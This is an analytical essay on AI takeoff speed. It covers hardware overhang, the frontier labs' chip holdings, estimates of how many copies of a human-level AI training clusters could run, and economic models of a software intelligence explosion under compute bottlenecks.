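Chess programs improved through both faster hardware and better methods, and the ratings do not show how much each contributed. According to the Internet Chess Club, the machine that ran the 1957 program carried out 42,000 instructions a second and took eight minutes over a move. That is about 20 million instructions per move. The processor on which the program Shredder 9 passed human level in 2005 ran at 1,200 million cycles a second, 300 times the clock speed of the 1984 home machine. At one instruction per cycle, it would have done the 1957 program's work for a move in about a sixtieth of a second. Methods improved as university researchers refined ways to skip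 lines of play that could not affect the choice of move.

Extra hardware produced diminishing gains, at least on the Elo scale. The blogger srconstantin reports that exponential growth in AlphaGo's hardware produced roughly linear growth in its rating, or less. A post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, also uses computer chess to illustrate diminishing returns to computing power. This conclusion depends on the choice of scale. Every 400 Elo points multiply the expected score ratio by ten, so linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in the odds of winning.

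Go needed new methods too. Earlier programs searched through possible games by random sampling. AlphaGo added deep neural networks and used much more hardware and data. Miles Brundage, whom srconstantin cites, argued that the result was not very surprising given the growth in hardware, data and effort. The next year's progress is harder to attribute to hardware, because better methods made the program stronger and it needed much less hardware to run. One commenter on Alexander's essay had described AlphaGo as running on a supercomputer with 1,200 ordinary processors and 170 graphics chips, but another pointed out that the version that beat Ke Jie ran on a single machine.

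In image recognition, a new method caused a jump in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet cut the error rate in the ImageNet contest to about 16%. Every entrant in 2010 and 2011 had got at least 25% of the pictures wrong. However, AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds that the jump was worth less than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The ImageNet collection, which had existed only since 2009, also contributed to the jump.

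Patel attributes AI's progress in mathematics to practice on problems with checkable answers. If the yearly growth rates Genewein and colleagues give for the past decade held from 2023 to 2026, the computing power behind leading AI also grew about fiftyfold in that time, or about 1,400-fold counting better algorithms. Passing the human range during that much growth is poor evidence that an AI could do the same on a fixed stock of computers.

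The slow crossings of the human range do not rule out a fast one. Chess programmers had to wait decades for faster processors, but a firm with far more computing power than its first human-level AI needed could use the extra power immediately. If faster hardware was the main cause of progress in chess, such a firm could skip much of the wait. If better methods were the main cause, the firm would still have to find better methods, and its spare computers would help only as far as they sped up that work.

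### From one field to general ability

The fields with good data on how long AI took to cross the human range are unusual. They have clear scores, and people tend to organise contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance. For some tasks the crossing time is unknown because, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes, developers tested their programs only against experts. Patel's rule applies to fields where answers can be checked and practice is easy to get, and much professional work meets neither condition.

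Combining results from different fields is also difficult. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions the practice of ranking humans and machines on a single scale of intelligence. Without such a scale, there is no single moment when an AI passes from human-level to superhuman. AI passes the human range at different times in different fields, and the slowest important field would set the date of general superhuman AI. Crossings have taken from three to 49 years, so their average is a poor guide to that date.

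A chess program also cannot use its skill at chess to write a better chess program. Every crossing in the table depended on human researchers, who worked at about the same speed throughout. A general AI at human level could do AI research itself, and AI Impacts concedes that past crossing times would be a poorer guide to the pace of progress in that case.

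## Will spare computing power be waiting for human-level AI?

A firm can skip the wait for faster hardware only if it already has more computing power than its first human-level AI needs. Large technology firms had a huge surplus in the 2010s, when even the biggest AI experiments cost a tiny fraction of the firms' budgets. Developers now use so much computing power that they compete for chips, and little useful hardware is idle. But training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the machines that train a human-level AI could run many copies of it afterwards.

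### The reserve of the 2010s

The largest AI experiment as of mid-2018 was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program that learned only from games against itself. Carey (2018) estimated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the experiment cost about $10 million. Google and Amazon were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development, or 2,000 times as much. That ratio is an upper limit on the spare computing power, because most of a research budget pays for other things.

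The reserve of spare computing power was shrinking quickly. The computing used in the largest experiment had grown 300,000-fold in six years, while the amount a dollar could buy took four to twelve years to grow tenfold. Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years and would reach $20 billion in about four years.

Growth slowed before that happened. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, which reportedly finished training in 2022. That is about 130 times Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero. If his trend had continued, it would have been about 100,000 times. The paper puts the trend since 2010 at 4.5-fold growth a year.

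Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, thought the rapid growth in computing power could just as easily mean that very capable AI was further away, although many people took it as a sign that such AI was near. If computing power had grown faster than people realised, each unit of it had contributed less to progress than they thought, and the growth would run into its limits sooner. The resulting slowdown could also lengthen the time from human-level to superhuman AI if developers had used up their spare computing power to reach human level.

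### Who has the chips now

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
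| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, and about 16 million were running if installation took three months. The five developers therefore used a little under 40% of the world's AI computing power, or about half if installation took six months.

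Google, whose resources inspired the original argument, still owns the most AI computing power. By the end of 2025 it had bought about a quarter of the world's AI chips, equivalent to roughly 5 million H100s. Google says that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and also runs Google's own Gemini models for companies. DeepMind shares the other half with services such as video recommendation. DeepMind could perhaps have tripled its computing power by taking over every chip Google owned. The 2018 ratio isn't directly comparable, because it compared a single experiment with a whole budget, but tripling is far less than the 2,000-fold increase that ratio suggested.

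The leading developers are also expanding faster than the world's supply of chips. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its computing power rose even more, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The world's total computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Quarterly chip sales have grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

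In an example from Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. With little share left to gain, they can then grow only as fast as the industry produces chips. For them to keep quadrupling their computing power, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

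Spending was still rising fast in the third quarter of 2026, when Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft made $230 billion of capital investments, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Every company except Microsoft invested more than the cash its business brought in. Hutcheson nevertheless thinks finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit (*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, 2026).

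MacAskill and Moorhouse thought in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before a shortage of electric power or some other limit stopped them. Even if they are right, this would not help a human-level AI that needed more hardware immediately, because the power stations and chips would take years to build.

### Would anybody leave hardware idle?

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 essay on Bostrom's book, rejects the idea of a hardware overhang. It argues that developers would run any promising AI on about as much hardware as they could get. For an overhang to exist, it argues, researchers would have to work for years on primitive machines and then scale up suddenly, just when the AI was almost finished.

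When the essay appeared, the largest experiment still used a tiny fraction of what Google could afford. But the essay was about promising systems, and developers did spend heavily once language models showed promise. By 2026, idle chips were hard to find. The hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% by May. Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, that "customer demand exceeds available compute".

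Developers with chips to spare have rented them out, even to competitors. SpaceX says in its S-1 that Anthropic will pay it $1.25 billion a month for part of its Colossus data centres (quoted in Willison, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the payment at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, and the total for all the deals named in Anthropic's filing at roughly $800 billion through 2036, some of it estimated. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a lower total, but by either figure Anthropic has reserved much of its future hardware years ahead.

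The objection overlooks that hardware already in use can be reassigned. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). If training an AI takes more computing power than running it, the hardware used for training can run many fast copies once training ends, even if the developer had no idle chips beforehand.

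### What developers use their computers for

The final training run, which produces the model that a developer releases, accounts for a small share of the developer's research computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. Two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, spent 12.3% and 22.6%. Most of the rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. These figures are shares of spending. Final runs may account for a larger share of the computation performed, because experiments often leave chips idle between jobs.

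Serving customers takes another large share. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, the latter figure according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. Its final training runs cost about $500 million, roughly 7% of the total. By 2025, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, paying customers for at most 27%, and free access for the rest.

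These shares suggest how much larger a training run could suddenly become. If OpenAI had spent its entire $500 million on one 100-day run, that run would have used about 27% of the company's average computing power in 2024. By stopping its experiments and cutting off its customers, OpenAI could have made the run nearly four times as large, which is a little less than a year's growth at the usual rate of 4.5-fold a year. OpenAI also does not always make its training runs as large as it could. Epoch AI estimates that the final run for GPT-5 used less computing than the one for GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's research computing budget was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

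A developer could move its computers from one use to another fairly quickly. Anthropic describes its computers as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and runs those workloads on several makes of chip. This supports the premise that a large firm can switch its existing computers to AI immediately, although the firm would lose revenue if it took machines from customers and slow its research if it took them from experiments.

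Running automated researchers might use only a small part of the stock of computing power. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that a leading developer that has automated its research will use only 5–10% of its computing power to run those researchers, 35% for their experiments and 20% to generate training data. If so, the number of copies a firm can run may matter less than how much each can do with the computing power available for experiments.

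### How many copies could the training machines run?

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is useful for a worked example because Meta published its size and the amount of training data. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Suppose training took 100 days. Using the rules of thumb from earlier, 6 operations per parameter for each training token and 2 for each generated token:

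- Training took 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.
- Generating a token takes 2 × 405 billion, or about 8.1 × 10¹¹ operations.
- If the same machines then generated text for 100 days, working just as efficiently, they could produce about 47 trillion tokens. That is three times the number in the training data, the same ratio as for a model of any size.
- There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so they would produce about 5.4 million tokens a second.
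- If a worker needs 10 tokens a second, that is enough for about 540,000 workers.

The example shows what the machines could run if they had trained a human-level AI instead of Llama 3.1, with the same amount of data and in the same time.

The number is so large because current models learn from far more text than a worker produces. At 10 tokens a second, one worker would produce 86 million tokens in 100 days, while Llama 3.1 learned from 15.6 trillion. If human-level AI learns from far less data, a developer could train it on far fewer machines. Those machines would run fewer copies, though the developer's other computers could run more.

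The estimate needs several corrections before it says much about real work.

**Chips are less efficient at generating text than at pretraining.** To estimate training costs, Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining. For reinforcement learning, which involves generating a lot of text, they give 5% to 20% in their article but 1% to 10% in its appendix. Depending on which range is right, generating text is roughly two to seven times less efficient. Published chip specifications can also be misleading because they emphasise arithmetic, so Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also rates chips by their memory and how fast they exchange data. That method can still be too optimistic. When Epoch AI tested it on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from 2026, a system of recent Nvidia chips delivered about half the predicted output,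 according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

**Current models reason at length.** Because of this, 10 tokens a second may not be enough to keep up with a person.

For some tasks, a developer may have the model make several attempts and keep the best result, which multiplies the computation by the number of attempts.

The following table applies these corrections in turn. The factor of five for efficiency is within the range that Denain and Wu's figures imply, and the other two factors are only illustrations.

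| Correction | Assumption | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 tokens a second per worker | 540,000 |
| Less efficient chips | One-fifth of the output | 108,000 |
| Longer reasoning | Ten times as many tokens for the same work | 10,800 |
| Several attempts | Four attempts per task | 2,700 |

An AI can work around the clock, so 2,700 of them would work as many hours as about 11,000 people on a 40-hour week. If the AI needed 1,000 times as many tokens to do the work, instead of 10 times as many, the machines could run only 27 copies. The premise that human-level AI runs on a small part of the stock would still be true, but 27 copies would add little to a firm that already employs thousands of researchers.

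Training increasingly includes reinforcement learning, which the example leaves out. If reinforcement learning doubled the computing used to train the model over the same 100 days, the developer would need twice as many machines, and those could run twice as many copies of the model. The developer would also have already set up the machines to generate text, because the model has to attempt tasks during reinforcement learning.

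### From one cluster to a whole company

A leading developer owns or rents far more machines than this example uses. About 15,000 H100 chips running at 30% of their peak speed could train Llama 3.1 in 100 days. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025. If all of them ran a model the size of Llama 3.1, the uncorrected estimate would be about 64 million workers, and the corrected one about 320,000. A human-level AI with ten times as many active parameters would cut both numbers to a tenth.

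*From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts that a developer could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers by 2027. He assumes that people think at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, the machines that trained Llama 3.1 could run 3.2 million workers before any corrections, six times the estimate above. His total is therefore not absurd for a very large company, but it assumes that the AI needs no more words than a person to solve a problem. Aschenbrenner calls the rate a rough estimate and says the exact numbers don't matter much to his argument, but they do matter if long reasoning and repeated attempts reduce 100 million researchers to a few hundred thousand.

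Estimates for cheaper models are even higher. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon run on cheap models. These agents would be human-level workers only if cheap models could do human-level work.

The number of copies would also keep growing after human-level AI arrived. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the "AI population" that can run at a given level of performance grows about 25-fold a year, with a factor of 10 from lower running costs and 2.5 from more hardware. On that trend, 2,700 workers would become nearly 70,000 a year later. The estimate for running costs is based on prices. For models with similar or better scores on a broad test of knowledge, these fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens in less than three years, but competition may have lowered prices faster than costs.

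More recent evidence suggests that hardware contributes more than a factor of 2.5. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the number of agents the world's chips could serve grew nearly twice as much as the chips' arithmetic speed. Much of the gain came from one unusually large improvement. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's GB300 chip can serve eight times as many agents as the older H200, but the next generation will serve only about 2.2 times as many as the GB300.

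### More copies, faster copies and better answers

Running more copies of an AI increases the amount of work it can do, but does not make any copy more capable. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who analysed positions and voted on moves suggested by four strong players. Research is easier to divide up than a chess game, because people can work on different problems, but adding more people of ordinary ability does not always make up for the lack of an exceptional one.

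A developer can instead run fewer copies at a higher speed. Models generate tokens one at a time, and a chip usually works on many requests at once so that each read of the model's parameters serves all of them. Handling fewer requests at once makes each answer arrive sooner but reduces the chip's total output. Aschenbrenner estimates that a developer could speed up its AI researchers from about 5 times human speed to about 100 times by running only a million copies.

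*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* doubts that extra hardware would easily speed up an AI, because many programs do not run faster on more processors unless someone finds a way to divide the calculation. This objection is weak against running separate copies, which hardly need to communicate, but stronger against speeding up a single copy. Chips that share the work on one token have to keep exchanging data, so at some point adding another chip no longer helps.

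Spare computing power can also improve an AI's answers by giving it longer to reason or more attempts. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson, who found that several such techniques could each replace about a tenfold increase in training compute, in exchange for somewhat more than ten times as much computing each time the model runs. Training compute usually takes about a year and a half to grow tenfold, so a firm with enough spare hardware could use one of these techniques to get the equivalent of that growth immediately.

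The firm gets that gain only if the AI reached human level without long reasoning, which many leading models already rely on. An AI that needed long reasoning to reach human level would also take more computing power to run, so the firm could run fewer copies. The firm could train a larger model to make further progress, but training would occupy the same machines for months, and the copies would have to run elsewhere.

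Making many copies is therefore the easiest way to use a sudden surplus of hardware. Making each copy faster works up to a limit, and making it think better may require new training. Thousands of extra researchers might find better algorithms, or they might mostly wait for computers to run their experiments. Which happens depends on how research works, not on how much hardware is available.

### Would a pause create an overhang?

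Some people argue that the hardware overhang is a reason to develop AI quickly. They reason that if developers always use a large part of the world's computing power for their best AI, no single breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of very fast copies. Progress would then be more gradual, and people would have time to adapt. Yudkowsky and Soares write that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this argument in 2023.

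The same reasoning counts against a pause in AI development. Suppose governments stopped firms from training new models for two years, but firms kept buying chips. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be about 11 times larger when training resumed. The world could then run 11 times as many copies of the first human-level AI, and developers could try much larger training runs straight away.

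However, firms might buy fewer chips during a pause. At least two-thirds of Anthropic's computing costs in early 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and a long pause would remove much of that demand. But its customers wanted more than it could supply, so it could have switched some of the machines to serving them. A pause that left existing models on sale would probably slow the growth of the chip stock without stopping it. A pause that also limited chip production could prevent most of that growth.

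Yudkowsky and Soares object that racing ahead would not keep progress gradual. An AI that at first needed a large share of the world's computing power might discover better algorithms and chip designs, and soon a thousand smarter-than-human AIs could be thinking much faster than people do. They see much room for such improvements, because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. If training needs the most computing power, finishing it frees hardware no matter how quickly developers got there.

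The point about freed hardware is a strong reply to the claim that racing prevents an overhang, since a developer can later take back chips from customers or from the next training run. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that Altman went on to build far more computing hardware, which adds to the stock that a future AI could use. Their comparison with the brain is less conclusive. It shows that much more efficient machines may be possible, but not how soon an AI could design them, and new chips would still take time to make.

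A pause could still make the eventual jump larger, because any chips firms bought in the meantime would add to the hardware freed after training. But Yudkowsky and Soares oppose racing mainly because nobody knows how to make AIs robustly care about what their designers want. Soares has argued that some steps in solving this problem have to wait for others. If he is right, a pause could be worthwhile even if it ended with a larger stock of chips, provided researchers used the time to make progress on the problem.

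## Can better software speed up progress on fixed hardware?

Thousands of copies of a human-level AI could start on AI research long before their owner had more computers. Until then, they could speed up progress only by improving software. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), software includes the algorithms that train a model, the enhancements developers add after training, and ways of using computing power while the model runs. If improvements in software kept accelerating progress without more computers, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

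### The feedback loop

Suppose AI does all AI research and the stock of computers stays fixed. Progress then runs in a loop:

1. Copies of the AI look for better algorithms and test them on the firm's computers.
2. They find a way to halve the computing an AI needs for a given piece of work.
3. The same computers can now do twice as much research.
4. The larger workforce looks for the next improvement, which is harder to find.

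Whether progress speeds up depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Developers have already made some of the easiest gains, which can't be repeated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples, removing duplicated text from training data and choosing a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data. If each halving of the computing power needed for the same performance takes twice as much work as the one before, a workforce that has also doubled needs just as long to find it, and progress stays steady.

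Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in their 2025 report for the research group Forethought, put this into a single number, *r*, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the last. The workforce has meanwhile doubled, so the time needed changes by half that factor:

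*time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)*

If the first doubling takes six months, the simplest model gives these times:

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 28.5 months | 148 months |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2.1 months | 38 months |
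| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 8 days | 20 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At *r* = 1.2, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the formula gives infinite efficiency after 55 months, which physical limits would prevent.

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, but the starting speed also matters. In this model, a firm with six times as many copies of its AI would finish the first doubling in one month instead of six. Even at *r* = 0.8, it would complete ten doublings in 25 months, sooner than the smaller firm would at *r* = 1.2. A large stock of computers could therefore produce rapid progress that later slows.

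Developers could use more efficient software to train better models, but nobody knows how many doublings in efficiency it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, instead measures progress in years at recent rates. They guess that software alone has about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten.

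### How researchers estimate r

Since AI has never done all AI research, estimates of *r* come from periods when people did it. Researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given performance had halved every 8.4 months. OpenAI's staff has doubled about every ten months since late 2022. When effort grows at a steady percentage rate, cumulative effort eventually doubles just as often, so *r* would be 10 ÷ 8.4, or about 1.2. This is only a rough guide, because the efficiency figure covers 2012 to 2023 and most of the staff growth came later.

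Tadepalli lists several published estimates alongside his own. One, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, comes from computer chess. Two come from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 Epoch AI post, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
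| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the ranges include values above and below 1, so the estimates do not show whether progress would speed up or slow down. The highest central estimate, for language models, also uses a weak measure of research effort. Ho and Whitfill counted papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields. For instance, language models rely on "residual connections", which owe a lot to work on computer vision. They had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they had to assume steady progress.

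They also measured research effort by OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff since November 2022. Training efficiency grew about threefold a year, while OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold. Computing accounts for roughly two-thirds of research costs, so they gave it two-thirds of the weight. Combined effort then grew about 3.2-fold a year, which puts *r* at about 0.96, half the value from the count of papers. This measure has the opposite fault of leaving out academic research, which OpenAI's work often draws on. Ho and Whitfill think academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at the companies, so including it would raise *r*.

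### What happens if research needs computers too

AI researchers learn which ideas work by running experiments, and experiments need computing power. If the stock of computers stays fixed, only part of the research effort can grow. The simplest model omits this limit because it treats AI researchers as the only input to research.

In an example from Ho and Whitfill, computing supplies two-thirds of research effort and researchers one-third, so a 1% increase in researchers alone raises effort by only a third of 1%. Their estimates of *r* would then fall by two-thirds, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Only the very top of the language-model range, which reaches 1.07, would still be above 1.

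Even this calculation assumes that researchers can replace computing fairly easily. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. For example, σ is 2 if a 1% rise in the price of researchers relative to computing leads firms to use 2% more computing per researcher. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a firm can make up for a shortage of one with enough of the other, but if σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the firm can achieve however much it has of the other. The threefold cut in *r* assumes that σ is exactly 1.

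Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, uses a standard formula to show what a lower value would mean. Let *K* be computing, *L* research labour and *Y* the speed of software progress, with all three equal to 1 today. If the two inputs have equal shares:

*Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)*, where σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

At ρ = −0.2, σ is about 0.83. With *K* fixed at 1, adding researchers shrinks *L*^(−0.2) toward zero, leaving only the computing term. The speed then approaches (½)^(−5) = 32, so even an unlimited number of researchers could not make progress more than 32 times as fast as today.

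| ρ | σ | Maximum speed with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times today's |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | No maximum |

Epoch AI has argued that a software explosion would end soon, based on an estimate that σ between workers and equipment in American manufacturing is about 0.7. At that value, progress could reach at most about six times today's speed. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, so the maximum could be from about 2 to 100 times today's speed.

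Progress could not stay at the maximum speed either. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so once adding researchers no longer helps, each improvement takes longer than the last. In Whitfill and Wu's model (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025), a σ below 1 allows an explosion only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. A fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion too, which they find fairly implausible.

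AI could still go from human-level to superhuman quickly without a sustained explosion. A single year at ten times today's speed would bring a decade's worth of software progress.

### Four companies and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if computing and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using much more computing per researcher. They tested this with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

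Their first model uses total research computing. It gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so computing and researchers would be good substitutes. A software explosion would then be possible if *r* were high enough.

In the second model, research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. As models have grown, the cost of these experiments has risen faster than wages. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would not speed up research unless the company also ran more experiments.

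The two answers depend heavily on the assumption that every company, in every year, spent a third as much on research computing as on training. The companies do not publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The ratio is hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's estimate that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget that year, though the two sources may define training differently.

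If the true ratio had stayed the same, using a wrong value for it would not distort either estimate of σ, because the statistical method allows for a constant error. But then the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run would not change either, and that number is one of the two inputs in the second model. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

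If total research computing were the right measure, as the first estimate assumes, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. The other data are also rough. The staff counts include people who do not do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. With so few companies and years, neither estimate is strong evidence.

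### Why computing might not hold research back much

Davidson thinks AI research depends less on a fixed stock of computers than the manufacturing figures suggest, partly because those figures come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment varied only about twofold. A software explosion could multiply the number of researchers by many thousands, and nobody has tested the formula that far. Estimates over longer periods also tend to put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because businesses eventually reorganise to make better use of whatever is plentiful. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research within days or weeks.

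The manufacturing figures also ignore differences in workers' skill and speed. Davidson cites a survey of only eight AI researchers, who guessed how much faster AI would improve if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was a sixfold speed-up, which is as large as the maximum that the manufacturing estimate allows for unlimited workers.

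If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can also run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can object that the useful experiments are those close to the size of the largest models, and that these grow along with the models. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, as training runs grew much faster than the world's AI computing power.

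That is a good argument against Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, because if σ were zero, extra researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker against a σ of about 0.8, because the number of researchers was rising quickly and could have made up for some of the loss. The argument also depends on algorithmic progress having kept up its pace, and Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for that quite weak.

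Davidson also finds it implausible that an unlimited number of extremely capable researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. They could design better experiments, test ideas on smaller models, stop failing experiments early and improve every part of the software. They might also find a way to improve AI that needs little computing power, and one would be enough. He bases this view on conversations with AI researchers, and admits that a sceptic could simply accept that the maximum speed-up is low.

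His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. The exact value matters more as research labour grows. With equal shares, a thousand times as much labour would speed up progress about 10 times at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times at ρ = 0. With 100,000 times as much labour, progress would speed up about 20 times at ρ = −0.2 and 316 times at ρ = 0.

Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, even if computing power is a bottleneck. Such an increase would equal about five years of progress at the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate for the past decade.

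### More copies and more capable copies

Most of these models measure research labour on a single scale, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Likewise, a huge number of copies of a weak AI could replace an AI that does work none of the copies can do.

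His own model therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve quickly.

Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and people must do the rest. If σ between tasks is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, even unlimited AI labour would raise total research output only about sixfold, because the human tasks would limit it. Now suppose AI can do almost every task, but the computers can supply only as much work as the existing human staff. Research output could then at most double, and teaching the AI more tasks would just divide the same computing power among more of them.

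For each kind of improvement, he calculates a number that must be above 1 for an explosion to occur. For efficiency, measured by the cost of running an AI rather than training it, that number is *r*. He estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an *r* of 1.07. If the true value were about 6% lower, *r* would no longer be above 1.

For capability, Tadepalli starts from the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures for each model. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to more training compute,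 and arrives at 3.45 for capability.

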